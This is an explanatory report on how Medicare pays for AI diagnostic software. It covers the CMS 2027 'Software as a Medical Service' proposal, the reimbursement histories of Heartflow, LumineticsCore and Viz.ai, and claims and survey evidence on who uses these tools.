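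CMS has ended this route, beginning with applications for fiscal 2028, because it was concerned that these applications received too little evaluation. It also repealed the matching route for device pass-through payments, which are temporary extra payments for new devices in the outpatient system. A company can still apply for an add-on payment, but it has to show substantial clinical improvement whether or not its device has the designation.

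CMS has a good argument for the repeal. The FDA grants the designation before anyone can know how well the device will work. And unlike coverage for patients in a study, an add-on payment doesn't require the hospital to collect any evidence.

The repeal will still be a serious setback for AI diagnostic tools. Few of them have trials that measure patients' health, and a company selling a triage program will struggle to show any benefit beyond a shorter wait for the radiologist. The add-on was one of the few ways such a company could earn money from Medicare while it collected better evidence. The repeal would be easier to defend if CMS found another way to pay for these tools during that period, but the proposed RAPID route would exclude most of them.

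### A proposal for software of its own

In July 2025, CMS asked for comments on how to pay for software in its proposals for both the physician and outpatient payment systems. On July 2, 2026, it proposed an interim policy for the outpatient system. It also proposed changing its name for these products from "Software as a Service", which usually means programs rented over the internet, to "Software as a Medical Service" (SaMS). The new name would cover clinical software that analyses patient data by algorithm, but not record systems, billing programs or other office software, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026).

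CMS named 36 codes as SaMS. They include AI diagnosis from retinal images, coronary blood flow estimates from CT scans, heart risk scores from ECGs, brain MRI comparison, eye-movement tests for concussion and prostate cancer mapping, as listed in Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. What would happen to a code depends on how Medicare paid for it in 2026:

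| Treatment in 2026 | Proposal for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Separate payment in an ordinary group (21 codes) | Move to a new technology group with a rate close to the 2026 one |
| Separate payment in a new technology group | Stay in the same group |
| Conditional packaging (Q1) | Keep the same group and the same condition |
| No separate payment | No change |
| Laboratory fee schedule (10 codes) | Move to new technology groups in the outpatient system |

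The 21 codes would keep roughly the same payment because CMS would look for a cost band that matches each code's current rate. Payments would still change somewhat, since every service in a band is paid the same amount. A program paid $280 in an ordinary group would move to the $201 to $300 band and be paid $250.50, a cut of about 11%. A program paid $210 would get about 19% more.

CMS considered packaging the Q1 codes in every case, which would have ended separate payment for them, but decided that this could interrupt patients' access to the tools. It also left alone the codes for which it already paid nothing. The proposal would therefore have made payment more stable for software that was already paid separately, without extending separate payment to other software. A program that loses its payment when the hospital uses it on the day of the scan would still lose it.

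### Full payment or a discount

The separately paid codes would get a new status indicator, O1. Under O1, as under S, a hospital would receive the full payment for each program it used. The new indicator would also let CMS tell software claims apart from claims for other new technologies.

CMS asked whether O1 should work like T instead, with a discount when a hospital bills for several programs at once. A hospital that ran three programs on one scan, each with a rate of $250.50, would receive $751.50 under the proposed rule and $501.00 with the T discount.

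Procedures done together are normally discounted because they share costs. A surgeon who performs two operations in one session needs the operating room and the anaesthetist only once. But a hospital that buys three programs from three companies pays three licence fees. If one developer sells all three, running the second and third on a scan it has already received costs it almost nothing, and Medicare might reasonably expect a lower price. Applying the discount only to programs from the same company would fit these costs better, although developers might then split their products between companies.

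The final physician rule for 2027 contains a similar compromise. When a clinician bills an office visit and certain minor procedures on the same day, Medicare pays the full rate for the most expensive service and 80% for the rest. Kent notes that CMS had proposed 50%.

CMS also worried about per-click fees, because a payment that rises with every use can encourage hospitals to use the software too often. If the per-click fee is $100 and Medicare pays $250.50, the hospital gains $150.50 each time, whether or not the patient needed the analysis. A subscription doesn't remove this incentive, because once the hospital has paid its annual fee, it keeps the whole $250.50 for each further use. Under either type of licence, the incentive comes from Medicare paying separately for an analysis that costs the hospital little to repeat.

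### The dispute over laboratory algorithms

Some laboratory tests use software to analyse data from an earlier test, for example to reinterpret a patient's genome sequence. Medicare has paid for ten such analyses under its separate fee schedule for laboratory tests. CMS proposed to treat them as SaMS.

CMS reasoned that the analysis is the same kind of service whether the software starts from an image or a lab result, and that it doesn't need a laboratory certified under federal law. CMS had earlier priced some of these tests by comparing them with others that use similar laboratory methods, but it now considers that comparison wrong for a service performed entirely on a computer (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). It also says companies often treat the cost of their algorithms as confidential, which leaves it with little information about what the service should cost.

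The change would matter to patients because Medicare generally doesn't charge them for lab tests, but they usually owe about 20% of the payment for an outpatient service. For an algorithm with a rate of $950.50, a patient without extra insurance would owe $190.10. CMS would also have to offset any rise in outpatient spending on these analyses by paying less for other outpatient services. The laboratory fee schedule has no such requirement.

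Several major laboratory organizations objected, according to Discoveries in Health Policy. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which represents about 3,100 laboratory professionals, also commented on a matching section of the proposed physician rule.

CMS is right that a program doesn't become a laboratory test just because its input came from a laboratory. But a genetic test is often useful only after software has interpreted the results, and a laboratory may sell both steps as one product. Separating them would give the patient two bills for what looks like one test. CMS also probably picked some of the ten codes in error, so it would need to clearly define a pure software analysis before moving the codes.

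### From the proposal to the 2027 rates

CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 3, 2026. Muoio (2026) reports that the rule raised rates by less than the proposed 2.4% and softened the changes hospitals had opposed, but kept them largely intact.

The SaMS terms described here are the ones CMS proposed in July, and the rates that apply from January 1, 2027 may differ. In the 2026 rule, for example, CMS raised the payment for two services that it had first proposed to package conditionally, according to the American College of Radiology's *CY2026 HOPPS Final Rule ACR Detailed Summary*. A hospital deciding whether to buy a program needs to check the program's code in the addendum to the November rule, which lists the final group, status indicator and rate of every outpatient code.

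CMS described its proposal as an interim step and put off choosing a permanent way to value software. It could treat software as a diagnostic test, a procedure, a hospital resource or a licence. In a separate program for chronic disease, it is already tying payment to patients' results. According to Discoveries in Health Policy, the proposal for 2028 will probably include a more developed plan.

CMS wants to use the interim period to collect data for that plan. A separate label for software would show how often hospitals bill for each program and which programs they use together, but not what hospitals pay for them. Claims contain the hospital's charges, and CMS's cost estimates from those charges are unreliable for software. To set a price based on cost, CMS would need developers' contracts with hospitals or a survey of what hospitals pay, like the one it conducted in 2026 for outpatient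 drugs.

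## What happened to the first tools that won both authorization and payment?

In December 2024, Dogra and colleagues counted only two AI tools with a permanent CPT code. One was Heartflow's blood-flow analysis, which estimates from a CT scan whether a narrowed artery is restricting blood to the heart. The other was LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Viz.ai's stroke software instead became the first AI tool to win a new technology add-on payment from Medicare.

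Heartflow's history is the easiest to follow because the company went public in August 2025 and now has to publish its results. It also offers three AI programs that run on the same scan, and insurers pay for only two of them.

### How the blood-flow analysis works

A patient with chest pain often has a CT scan of the coronary arteries, the vessels that supply the heart. The scan shows how narrow an artery has become, but not whether enough blood still gets through. To find out, a doctor can thread an instrument into the artery and compare the pressure on either side of the narrowing. The result, called fractional flow reserve, runs from 1.0 (no restriction) to 0.0 (complete blockage). At 0.80 or below, doctors consider opening or bypassing the artery.

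Heartflow estimates the same number without the invasive procedure. Heartflow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors for 2025, describes the process:

1. The hospital sends the CT scan to Heartflow's servers.
2. Machine-learning models trace the arteries and build a 3D model of them.
3. Human analysts check the model and correct it where necessary.
4. A simulation calculates the flow and pressure of blood throughout the model.
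5. The doctor receives a colour-coded map with a value for every point in the main arteries.

The analysts make Heartflow's product more expensive to run than most software. In 2025 the company spent $40.8 million producing its analyses, or about $190 for each of the 219,000 patients it assessed. A fair price therefore has to cover some labour as well as development. The labour required is shrinking because Heartflow uses the analysts' corrections to train newer versions of its models.

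### The evidence for the FDA

Earlier trials had shown that fractional flow reserve helps doctors choose who should get a stent. In FAME 1, which enrolled 1,005 patients, doctors treated every artery that looked too narrow in one group and only those with a low flow value in the other. Major cardiac events followed in 18.3% of the first group and 13.2% of the second. In FAME 2, patients with low values did better with a stent and drugs than with drugs alone, mainly because fewer of them needed an urgent procedure later. Rates of death and heart attack did not differ significantly.

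Most AI companies have no such trials to build on. Heartflow could argue that its estimate was useful just by showing that it agreed with a measurement doctors already had good reason to trust.

Heartflow tested its analysis in a trial called NXT, which covered 254 patients and 484 arteries at ten centres in Europe, Asia and Australia. All the patients had both the CT scan and the invasive measurement. Heartflow's analysis classified 86% of the arteries correctly, compared with 65% for the CT scan alone. The FDA granted De Novo authorization on November 26, 2014, based on this trial, which had no American centres.

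Heartflow has since obtained at least seven more clearances for new versions, features and wording. It has also made smaller changes without asking the FDA, recording its reasons in what the industry calls a letter to file.

### Nine years to a permanent code

Clinics first billed for the analysis under four temporary codes. In November 2021 CMS set a national price for the main code in the Physician Fee Schedule, although it usually leaves the pricing of temporary codes to regional contractors.

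CMS first proposed to copy the hospital outpatient rate, which it calculates from hospitals' charges. The RUC objected that the law required prices in doctors' offices to be based on data about practice expenses. According to Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Publishes Final Rules for Physicians, and Hospital Outpatient Services, CY2022* (2021), CMS replied that a 2014 law lets it use many other kinds of data. It eventually copied the relative value units of another service priced in the $900 range, close to the hospital rate.

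Heartflow was lucky in this respect. In the same rule, CMS settled on $200.15 as the cost of iRhythm's Zio patch, a heart monitor worn on the skin. That figure had been missing, but CMS still declined to set a national price for the service that uses the patch.

The permanent code, 75580, took effect on January 1, 2024, a little over nine years after the De Novo authorization. HeartFlow (2024) credits a joint request from the American College of Cardiology, the American College of Radiology and the Society of Cardiovascular Computed Tomography. The societies could point to growing use and to the 2021 American guidelines on chest pain, which gave coronary CT scans their strongest recommendation and the company's analysis a moderate one.

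Medicare's hospital rate for Heartflow's software rose by about 7% in 2024 to $997, and to $1,017 in 2025, according to Heartflow (2024). Medicare had been paying hospitals only $175 for the scan that the software analyses, less than a fifth of the software rate. In 2025 CMS raised the scan rate to $357 after a campaign by medical societies. That increase mattered to Heartflow almost as much as its own rate, because a hospital that loses money on the scans has little reason to do more of them.

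Heartflow charges hospitals for each analysis a doctor chooses to view. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 averaged about $890 per paid analysis worldwide. A US hospital paying that average would have kept roughly $120 of Medicare's payment, before covering its own costs.

By the end of 2025, insurers covering about 99% of insured Americans had policies to pay for the blood-flow analysis, but use was still uneven. The company assessed 195,000 US patients that year, which it estimates was about 19% of all coronary CT scans in the country. The analysis is meant for arteries that are 40% to 90% narrowed, which appear in only about a third of scans. If nearly all of the 195,000 patients had the blood-flow analysis, it may have reached more than half of the patients it is meant for.

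The wait was expensive. Heartflow (2026) reports accumulated losses of $1.09 billion by the end of 2025, when annual revenue had reached $176.0 million. That year the company spent $134.3 million on selling and administration, about twice what it spent on research. Not all of this money went toward securing payment, but a company with less patient investors might have failed long before 2024.

### Did it save money?

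Insurers wanted to know whether a $1,000 analysis would pay for itself by preventing invasive tests. The most favourable evidence comes from PLATFORM, a Heartflow-sponsored study of 584 patients at 11 European and British centres. It compared patients whose doctors followed the usual invasive route with later patients who had a CT scan and, where needed, Heartflow's analysis. The rate of unnecessary invasive tests fell from 73% to 12%, and costs after a year were 32% lower.

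That is a large saving, but the researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random, and they compared Heartflow with the most expensive alternative. The potential saving is much smaller for a patient whose doctor would otherwise have ordered a cheap exercise test.

PRECISE, also sponsored by Heartflow, was a stronger test. It randomly assigned 2,103 people at 65 centres in North America and Europe to usual testing or to a CT scan with the blood-flow analysis. Among patients who had an invasive test, 71.9% went on to have a procedure to open or bypass an artery, compared with 30.5% under usual care. Invasive tests that led to no treatment fell by 69%. Follow-up lasted about a year, and Heartflow's summary for investors gives no figures for deaths or heart attacks.

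The same results can look good to a hospital and less good to an insurer that has to pay for more procedures. Patients in the Heartflow group were 78% more likely to be identified as needing an artery opened. Heartflow calculates that this would raise a hospital's net revenue from invasive heart procedures by 20% on average.

The saving can easily disappear. In a hypothetical group of 100 scanned patients, suppose 34 need the analysis, at $1,017 each, for a total of $34,578. If the results spare ten of them an invasive test costing $3,000, the insurer saves $30,000 on tests and ends up $4,578 worse off. If they spare 15, it ends up $10,422 ahead, unless more patients also get stents.

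Heartflow lists a second large randomized trial, FORECAST, as part of its evidence but gives no results from it when describing its key studies. The only cost saving for insurers in that description comes from PLATFORM.

An independent trial has since supported the claim about invasive tests. Heartflow's *Late Breaking Data from Independent Government-Funded Trial at ESC* (2026) reports that unnecessary invasive procedures fell by nearly half in FUSION, published in August 2026. The reduction was smaller than in PRECISE, though the two trials may not have counted the same procedures.

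The best evidence on patients' health is about the CT scan itself. In SCOT-HEART, a Scottish trial of 4,146 people that Heartflow did not fund, patients who had a CT scan as well as standard care had 41% fewer deaths and non-fatal heart attacks after five years than those who had standard care alone. Their doctors had also prescribed more preventive drugs. The trial supports doing more scans, which helps Heartflow's business, but it didn't measure what the blood-flow analysis adds.

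### What happened when insurers began to pay for plaque analysis

Heartflow's second paid product uses the same scan to measure plaque, the fatty and calcified deposits in the same arteries. It is useful for about 60% of patients scanned, more than the first product, because doctors can treat plaque with drugs before it blocks an artery.

Plaque analysis had a temporary code and a payment rate in 2021, according to HeartFlow, about a year before the FDA cleared it in October 2022. Four of Medicare's seven regional contractors agreed to cover it from November 24, 2024. Commercial insurers began covering it in October 2025, after EviCore, whose imaging guidelines many of them use, added it to those guidelines. UnitedHealthcare was among them, although its general policy treats services with temporary codes as unproven. Plaque analysis received a permanent code, 75577, in January 2026.

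The contractors covered the plaque analysis before there was evidence that it helped patients live longer. Heartflow credits DECODE, a study of 100 patients, with supporting Medicare coverage. Three cardiologists agreed on a treatment plan for each patient from the CT scan and medical history, then reconsidered it after seeing the plaque analysis. They changed the plan for 66 patients, usually to recommend more intensive drug treatment. The study measured only what the doctors would recommend. Another study, of 237 patients, had shown that the plaque measurements closely matched those from an ultrasound probe inside the artery.

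Heartflow began collecting stronger evidence in March 2024 with DECIDE, a registry that enrolled about 22,000 patients at 30 US sites. *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Wallace, 2026) reports one-year results for more than 6,000 patients. Those whose doctors used plaque analysis had 34% fewer major cardiovascular events than similar patients who had only the scan, and half the rate of heart attacks. Within 90 days, half of the plaque-analysis group had reached their cholesterol target, compared with 35% of the others.

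The cholesterol result makes the rest more believable, since lower cholesterol is one way the tool could prevent heart attacks. But the researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics instead of assigning them at random, and doctors who order an extra analysis may be more attentive in ways that aren't recorded. The difference is also larger than better drug treatment alone would usually produce in one year.

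Use grew quickly once payment was in place. Medicare set its 2026 rate for plaque analysis at $950.50 in hospitals, according to the American College of Cardiology, and $1,026 in doctors' offices, according to MarketBeat (2025). Heartflow had 489 US customers for plaque analysis at the end of 2025 and expects about 1,300 by the end of 2026. Over the same period, the share of insured Americans whose plan covers it rose from about 75% to 82%.

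In the third quarter of 2026, Heartflow's paid analyses of both kinds rose 89.5% from a year earlier to 98,155, and its revenue rose 57% to $72.9 million. US plaque analyses brought in $11.8 million of that revenue. Revenue per analysis fell from about $890 to about $740, most likely because hospitals still pay less for plaque analysis. Heartflow is raising the price of plaque analysis in steps, and the next increase is due in early 2027.

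The table compares the two paid products with RoadMap, a third program that marks narrowed arteries to speed up the reading of the scan.

| | Blood-flow analysis | Plaque analysis | RoadMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorization | November 2014 | October 2022 | October 2022 |
| Permanent code | January 2024 | January 2026 | Not sold separately |
| Years from authorization to permanent code | 9.1 | 3.2 | – |
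| Insured Americans with coverage | About 99% | About 82% | – |
| Use | Most of the 195,000 US patients assessed in 2025 | About 1,300 US customers expected by the end of 2026 | Sent with every usable scan at customer hospitals |
| Years from authorization to that use | 11 | 4 | Under 1 to first customers |

The FDA cleared plaque analysis and RoadMap in the same month. Plaque analysis spread slowly until insurers agreed to pay, but RoadMap spread without any payment because Heartflow includes it for its customers. The company can afford this because RoadMap makes the scans about 25% quicker to read, and doctors use it to decide whether to order the paid analyses. Heartflow also sends them a list of the patients who qualify, so ordering takes one click. This is convenient, but it is the arrangement that makes CMS worry about per-use fees.

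The case of plaque analysis doesn't prove that insurers' decisions caused the growth. Heartflow deliberately limited its marketing until coverage improved, so hospitals heard more about the product just as they began to get paid for it. It also had existing contracts and software connections at more than 1,400 US hospitals and clinics. The second product got a permanent code in a third of the time the first took, which a new company could not expect to match.

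Hospitals take time to change their habits even when they are paid for using a tool. Heartflow says new customers need about a year to reach nearly full use of its blood-flow analysis, because the doctors who refer patients also have to learn when to order the scan.

### An eye test that needs no doctor

LumineticsCore's code, 92229, took effect in 2021 and was the first permanent CPT code for an AI service. The test was hard to price because Medicare's payment includes nothing for a doctor's work, and according to Dogra and colleagues, CMS has acknowledged that its method for calculating practice expense suits AI poorly. Heartflow avoided much of this problem because hospitals were already billing for its analysis, so CMS had a rate to imitate.

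The customers are also different. Heartflow sells to hospitals that already have a CT scanner and need no new equipment. A family doctor who wants to test patients with diabetes needs a retinal camera, a place to put it and someone trained to use it. If a practice paid $12,000 for the camera and kept $10 from each test after paying the developer and staff, it would need to do 1,200 tests to recover the cost. At one test per patient per year, that would take under ten months for a practice with 1,500 diabetic patients and four years for one with 300.

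So the same code and price can be enough for a large clinic but not for a small one, yet patients of small practices may have the most trouble getting to an eye specialist. Fee-for-service also pays the practice nothing for the test's main benefit, preventing blindness years later.

### A temporary payment for stroke software

The FDA authorized Viz.ai's stroke software in 2018. Most patients with a blocked brain artery are admitted to the hospital, and Medicare's fixed payment for the stay already covered their scans. A CPT code would have brought the hospital no extra money, so the add-on payment was the obvious way to get a separate payment from Medicare.

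Stroke was a good first case for the add-on payment. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, so a faster alert could plausibly reduce disability, even before anyone runs a trial. Hospital stays for stroke can also cost enough to trigger the payment.

Viz.ai's approval had shown that software could qualify, but later applicants still had to prove that their own products offered an advantage, often over software already on the market. CMS rejected an application for software that flags suspected blood clots in the lungs and another for software that scores early stroke damage on a head CT, because it decided that neither tool substantially improved on existing technology.

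In June 2024 the American College of Radiology asked CMS to create a separate add-on payment route for valuable AI tools. The proposed criteria were whether a tool does something that was not possible before, whether existing technology already meets the need, and whether performance data and doctors' opinions support the tool's value. CMS has since moved in the opposite direction by ending the easier route for Breakthrough devices.

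An add-on payment lasts three years at most, after which hospitals need another reason to buy the software. A hospital that performs emergency clot removals might gain enough from treating more patients to justify the fee. A hospital that only transfers these patients would pay for the software while another hospital earned the income, even if the patient benefited most from the early alert.

Heartflow, LumineticsCore and Viz.ai all won both authorization and payment. The experiences of the two rejected tools' makers, and of the hundreds of companies that never applied for a code or an add-on, would give a better idea of the usual result. The three histories show that payment is possible, and Heartflow's shows that use can grow quickly once a tool is paid for, but they don't show how many equally good tools failed because they weren't paid for.

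## How often are authorized tools used, and by whom?

Nobody counts every use of an AI diagnostic tool in the United States, so researchers rely on claims data (the bills that clinics send to insurers) and surveys of hospitals and doctors. Only about one in 2,000 commercially insured adults had a claim for an AI service between 2018 and 2023, but more than half of US hospitals now report using AI to help interpret medical images. Much of the difference comes from tools that have no billing code of their own and so don't appear in claims.

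### Claims from 2018 to 2023

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, made the first national count of medical AI use based on billing codes. They searched the AMA's code lists and insurers' policies for services that a manufacturer or another organization described as AI, and excluded codes that clinics also use for products without AI. This left 16 procedures with 32 codes, a few of them for treatments such as insulin dosing. They then searched for these codes in 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023, mostly from commercial insurers. They estimated that their database held about 40% of all US claims.

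| Service | Code first usable | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary blood-flow analysis | 2018 | 67,306 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2021 | 15,097 |
| Coronary plaque analysis | 2021 | 4,459 |
| Liver MRI analysis | 2021 | 2,428 |
| Multi-organ MRI analysis | 2022 | 591 |
| Breast ultrasound analysis | 2022 | 552 |
| Poor heart function from an ECG | 2023 | 435 |
| Nine other procedures | 2022–2023 | 642 |

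Only the coronary blood-flow analysis and the eye test had more than 10,000 claims. All 16 procedures together had 91,510 claims, about one in every 120,000 in the database. Half of the procedures' codes were about a year old or less, which partly explains the low numbers. But the code for software that looks for spinal fractures on CT scans was 17 months old and appeared in a single claim.

Zink, Boone and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare*, examined every traditional Medicare claim for the coronary blood-flow analysis from 2018 to 2022. Annual claims rose from 1,083 to 12,363, and Medicare spent $18.2 million on the analysis over the five years. Only 343 hospitals billed for it. The typical hospital among them submitted 30 claims, and the busiest fifth submitted 67.5% of the total.

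The 28,343 claims in that study were for only 15,873 patients, probably because a hospital and a doctor could each bill for part of the same analysis.

Insurers also refuse many claims. Joshua Liao of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center and colleagues examined radiologists' bills to traditional Medicare for 23 AI services from 2018 to 2023. Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that Medicare paid for 39,535 of the 83,392 services, or 47%. Coronary blood-flow analyses made up 91% of the services it paid for.

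Medicare paid for about 78% of the services that radiologists billed from 2019 to 2022, but only 32% of the 53,586 they billed in 2023. The researchers could not tell from the data why Medicare refused the rest. Radiologists may have begun billing for newer services before the regional contractors agreed to cover them. For 2023, counting submitted claims therefore gives a total more than three times as high as counting paid ones.

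*AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the law and consulting firm Manatt, has the broadest Medicare count and includes Medicare Advantage. The number of people with a claim for an AI service rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023. A clinical trial of ECG software at the Mayo Clinic probably inflated the 2023 figure. Almost 40,000 Medicare patients received that service in the first year it had a billing code. Excluding all of them would leave about 65,000, still 25 times the 2018 figure.

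### Why use can grow by 2,000% and still be rare

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of 15,994,063 commercially insured adults for 11 AI services. Between 2018 and 2023 they found 14,133 uses by 8,272 people, and 75% of the uses were coronary blood-flow analyses. Annual use rose by nearly 2,000%. Dividing the uses by the number of adults gives these rates:

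| | 2018 | 2023 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 335 | 6,939 | 14,133 |
| Uses per 100,000 adults | 2.1 | 43.4 | 88.4 |

Doctors used the software about twice per 100,000 insured adults in 2018 and 43 times per 100,000 in 2023. Use grew 21 times as high, or by about 83% a year, largely because it was close to zero in 2018. Doctors still did not use the software for more than 99.9% of insured adults in 2023.

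The annual rates are rough because they are based on all 16 million people eligible over the whole period, and fewer were probably enrolled in any one year. If only half were enrolled in 2023, the rate that year would be 87 per 100,000, which is still low.

Most adults have no reason to have their coronary arteries scanned, so a low rate is not necessarily a problem, and patients who do have the scan are a better comparison. Zink and colleagues found that only 2.2% of Medicare patients who had a diagnostic scan between 2018 and 2022 also had the blood-flow analysis. Even though the analysis suits only about a third of scans, most of the patients who might have benefited probably went without it in those years.

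### Claims since 2023

All of these counts are now history. They end in 2023 or earlier, before either of Heartflow's paid products had a permanent code.

*AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Pajerowski, 2026) extends the count to December 2025, using 48 codes and a national sample of claims. The number of patients who received at least one of the services in a month rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025, or by roughly two-thirds a year. This growth was a little slower than before but from a much higher starting point. Monthly payments rose from $1.6 million to a peak of $6.3 million in October 2025. These figures show a trend within the sample, not national totals, and some of the codes are for treatments rather than diagnosis.

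Few providers bill for these services. In late 2025, about 1,000 did so each month, although the published price lists of four large insurers included rates for more than 200,000 organizations. Pajerowski, who writes for the price-data company Serif Health, concludes that the means of payment are largely in place and that early adopters account for most of the billing.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 1,000 providers come from a sample of claims and the 200,000 organizations from full price lists. A clinic can also have an agreed rate for analysing heart scans without owning a scanner. Even so, use is concentrated, and four hospital organizations, including Stanford Health Care and Nebraska Methodist Hospital, each received more than $3 million for these services in 2025.

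### What claims leave out

Claims data miss most of the ways in which a hospital can use AI without billing for it separately. Wu and colleagues describe several, and others follow from how hospitals buy software:

- **Subscriptions.** A hospital may pay a yearly fee for a program that marks suspected findings, then bill for the scans under their ordinary codes.
- **AI built into equipment.** GE includes its Critical Care Suite in some of its X-ray systems, so nobody bills for the software.
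- **Shared codes.** Clinics use code 77066 for mammograms with computer-aided detection, whether the program dates from the 1990s or uses current methods.
- **Inpatient software.** Hospitals claim Medicare's add-on payment for tools such as Viz.ai's through a separate coding system.
- **Patients who pay themselves.** RadNet, a chain of imaging centres, has offered women an AI reading of their mammograms for $60.
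- **Pilot studies.** A hospital that is only testing a tool may not bill anyone for it.

These omissions matter most in radiology, which accounts for about three-quarters of the FDA's 1,614 authorized devices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their count underrepresents radiology because radiologists usually bill under codes that are not specific to AI. Coronary blood-flow analysis had no older equivalent, so it needed a new code. That code makes its use easy to count, which partly explains its large share of AI claims.

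### What hospitals and radiologists report

Surveys can count tools that nobody bills for. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) provides the best recent figure. It estimates that 55% of US hospitals use AI to help interpret medical images, based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to a 2025 American Hospital Association survey. Of the hospitals that do, 73% get all of these AI tools from sources other than the company that supplies their electronic patient records.

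In the same survey, 81% of hospitals use AI of some kind, but this higher figure is less informative about diagnosis because the most common use is software that writes clinical notes from a recorded conversation. Similarly, AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* cites a 2026 AMA survey in which more than 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, most often to summarize research or write notes.

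How a study defines "using AI" can greatly change the result. Friebel, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*, analyzed a different survey by the same association, from 2024. They found that only 32.7% of not-for-profit and government hospitals had adopted clinical AI, even though the definition covered prediction, surgery and patient communication as well as diagnosis. They counted only hospitals that reported full integration in at least one area. This excluded hospitals that said they were expanding their use, which were presumably already using AI.

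Two other surveys covered imaging. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a 2022 survey of hospital leaders, radiologists, IT staff and other health professionals. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports a survey of Society of Breast Imaging members, published in August 2026.

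| Source | Year of survey | Who answered | Counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Charitable Trusts | 2022 | 491 health professionals | AI imaging tools in clinical use | 44% |
| Friebel and colleagues | 2024 | 2,104 not-for-profit and government hospitals | Full integration in at least one clinical area | 32.7% |
| Richwine and colleagues | 2025 | 2,203 hospitals | AI that helps interpret images | 55% |
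| AuntMinnie | Published 2026 | 215 breast radiologists | AI that detects breast cancer | 47% |

The table can't show a trend, because each survey asked different people a different question.

Surveys can also mislead if people who use AI are more willing to answer questions about it. Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) surveyed breast radiologists in May 2024 for *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* and received 162 replies, a response rate of 7.2%. The hospital surveys are more reliable because more than half of hospitals responded, and Richwine and colleagues weighted the answers to match hospitals nationally.

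### How both results can be true

Suppose a hospital reads 100,000 scans a year. Its triage software checks 8,000 head CTs for bleeding, and its doctors order 60 AI analyses of coronary blood flow, so it uses AI on about 8% of its scans. A survey would count this hospital as an AI user, the same as one that runs software on every scan. Claims data would show only the 60 blood-flow analyses.

Nearly half of the breast radiologists in the 2026 survey had implemented software to detect cancer on mammograms, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues counted such software, because it has no billing code of its own.

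Insurance claims show how often clinics try to get paid separately for AI, but they are a poor measure of how often clinics use it. Surveys show that AI imaging tools have reached many hospitals, but not whether doctors there use them on most patients or only a few. The share of scans that AI software analyses would be a better measure, and hospitals could calculate it from their image archives, but none of these sources reports it.

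### Cities, incomes and teaching hospitals

The claims studies show more clearly who receives the AI services that clinics bill for. Wu and colleagues studied 22,704 zip codes with at least one hospital, clinic or similar organization. In 2,182 of them, a provider had billed for AI at least once.

| Type of zip code | Share with an AI claim | Share among other zip codes |
|---|---|---|
| Has an academic hospital | 71% | 9% |
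| Metropolitan | 14% | 3% |
| Median household income above $100,000 | 18% | 9% |

The figure for academic hospitals probably overstates their lead. A zip code needs only one claim to be in the first group, and a large teaching hospital treats so many patients that it is likely to have at least one.

AI claims come from only slightly more urban areas than other medical claims. Of the zip codes with AI claims, 89% were metropolitan, compared with 87% of those in a random sample of other claims. The difference in income was larger, with high-income areas making up 32% of the zip codes with AI claims and 17% of those in the sample.

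Equipment explains part of the difference between hospitals. According to Zink and colleagues, only about 43% of acute-care hospitals billed Medicare for the heart scan that the blood-flow analysis needs, and 17% of those, or about 7% of all acute-care hospitals, also billed for the analysis. A small hospital without the right scanner could not use the software even if Medicare paid generously for it.

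Among hospitals that had the scanner, those that billed for the analysis were larger than those that did not, with an average of 438 beds compared with 241. They were also more likely to belong to a larger health system (87% compared with 75%) and slightly more likely to make a profit (84% compared with 79%).

The pattern is similar in surveys covering AI of all kinds. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a larger system were 13 percentage points more likely to use AI than independent ones, after adjusting for other characteristics. Hospitals in the most deprived areas were 6 points less likely to use it. In the survey that Friebel and colleagues analyzed, 7 of 103 for-profit hospitals not owned by private equity (6.8%) had adopted clinical AI, but only a quarter of such hospitals responded.

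In 2023, Manatt found 136 recipients of AI services per million Medicare patients in Vermont and nearly 13,000 per million in Minnesota, where the Mayo Clinic has its headquarters. Wisconsin and Arizona, which had the next highest rates, also have Mayo hospitals. A Mayo trial may therefore explain much of the high rates in these states, and its effect would disappear when the trial ended.

### Patients and their insurance

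Among Medicare patients who had the heart scan, those who also had the blood-flow analysis were less likely than the rest to be on Medicaid (7.5% versus 10.7%), slightly more likely to be white (87.5% versus 85.5%), and more likely to be men (52.6% versus 45.3%). The difference in sex may have a medical explanation, since men tend to develop coronary disease earlier than women.

To test whether the differences arose only because richer and poorer patients go to different hospitals, Zink and colleagues compared patients of the same clinician and still found differences. The study could not show whether the patients who went without the analysis needed it, so it does not prove unfair treatment. But it does mean that bringing the software to more hospitals might not remove the differences.

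Insurance claims provide little information about people with the least access to care. None of these studies focuses on people whose only insurance is Medicaid, and uninsured people have no claims.

Among commercially insured adults who had an AI service, 44% belonged to preferred provider organizations, which offer a wide choice of doctors. 32% had high-deductible plans, in which patients pay more of the early costs themselves. Only 12% belonged to health maintenance organizations, which usually limit patients to a network and often require a referral from a family doctor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these restrictions may reduce the use of AI.

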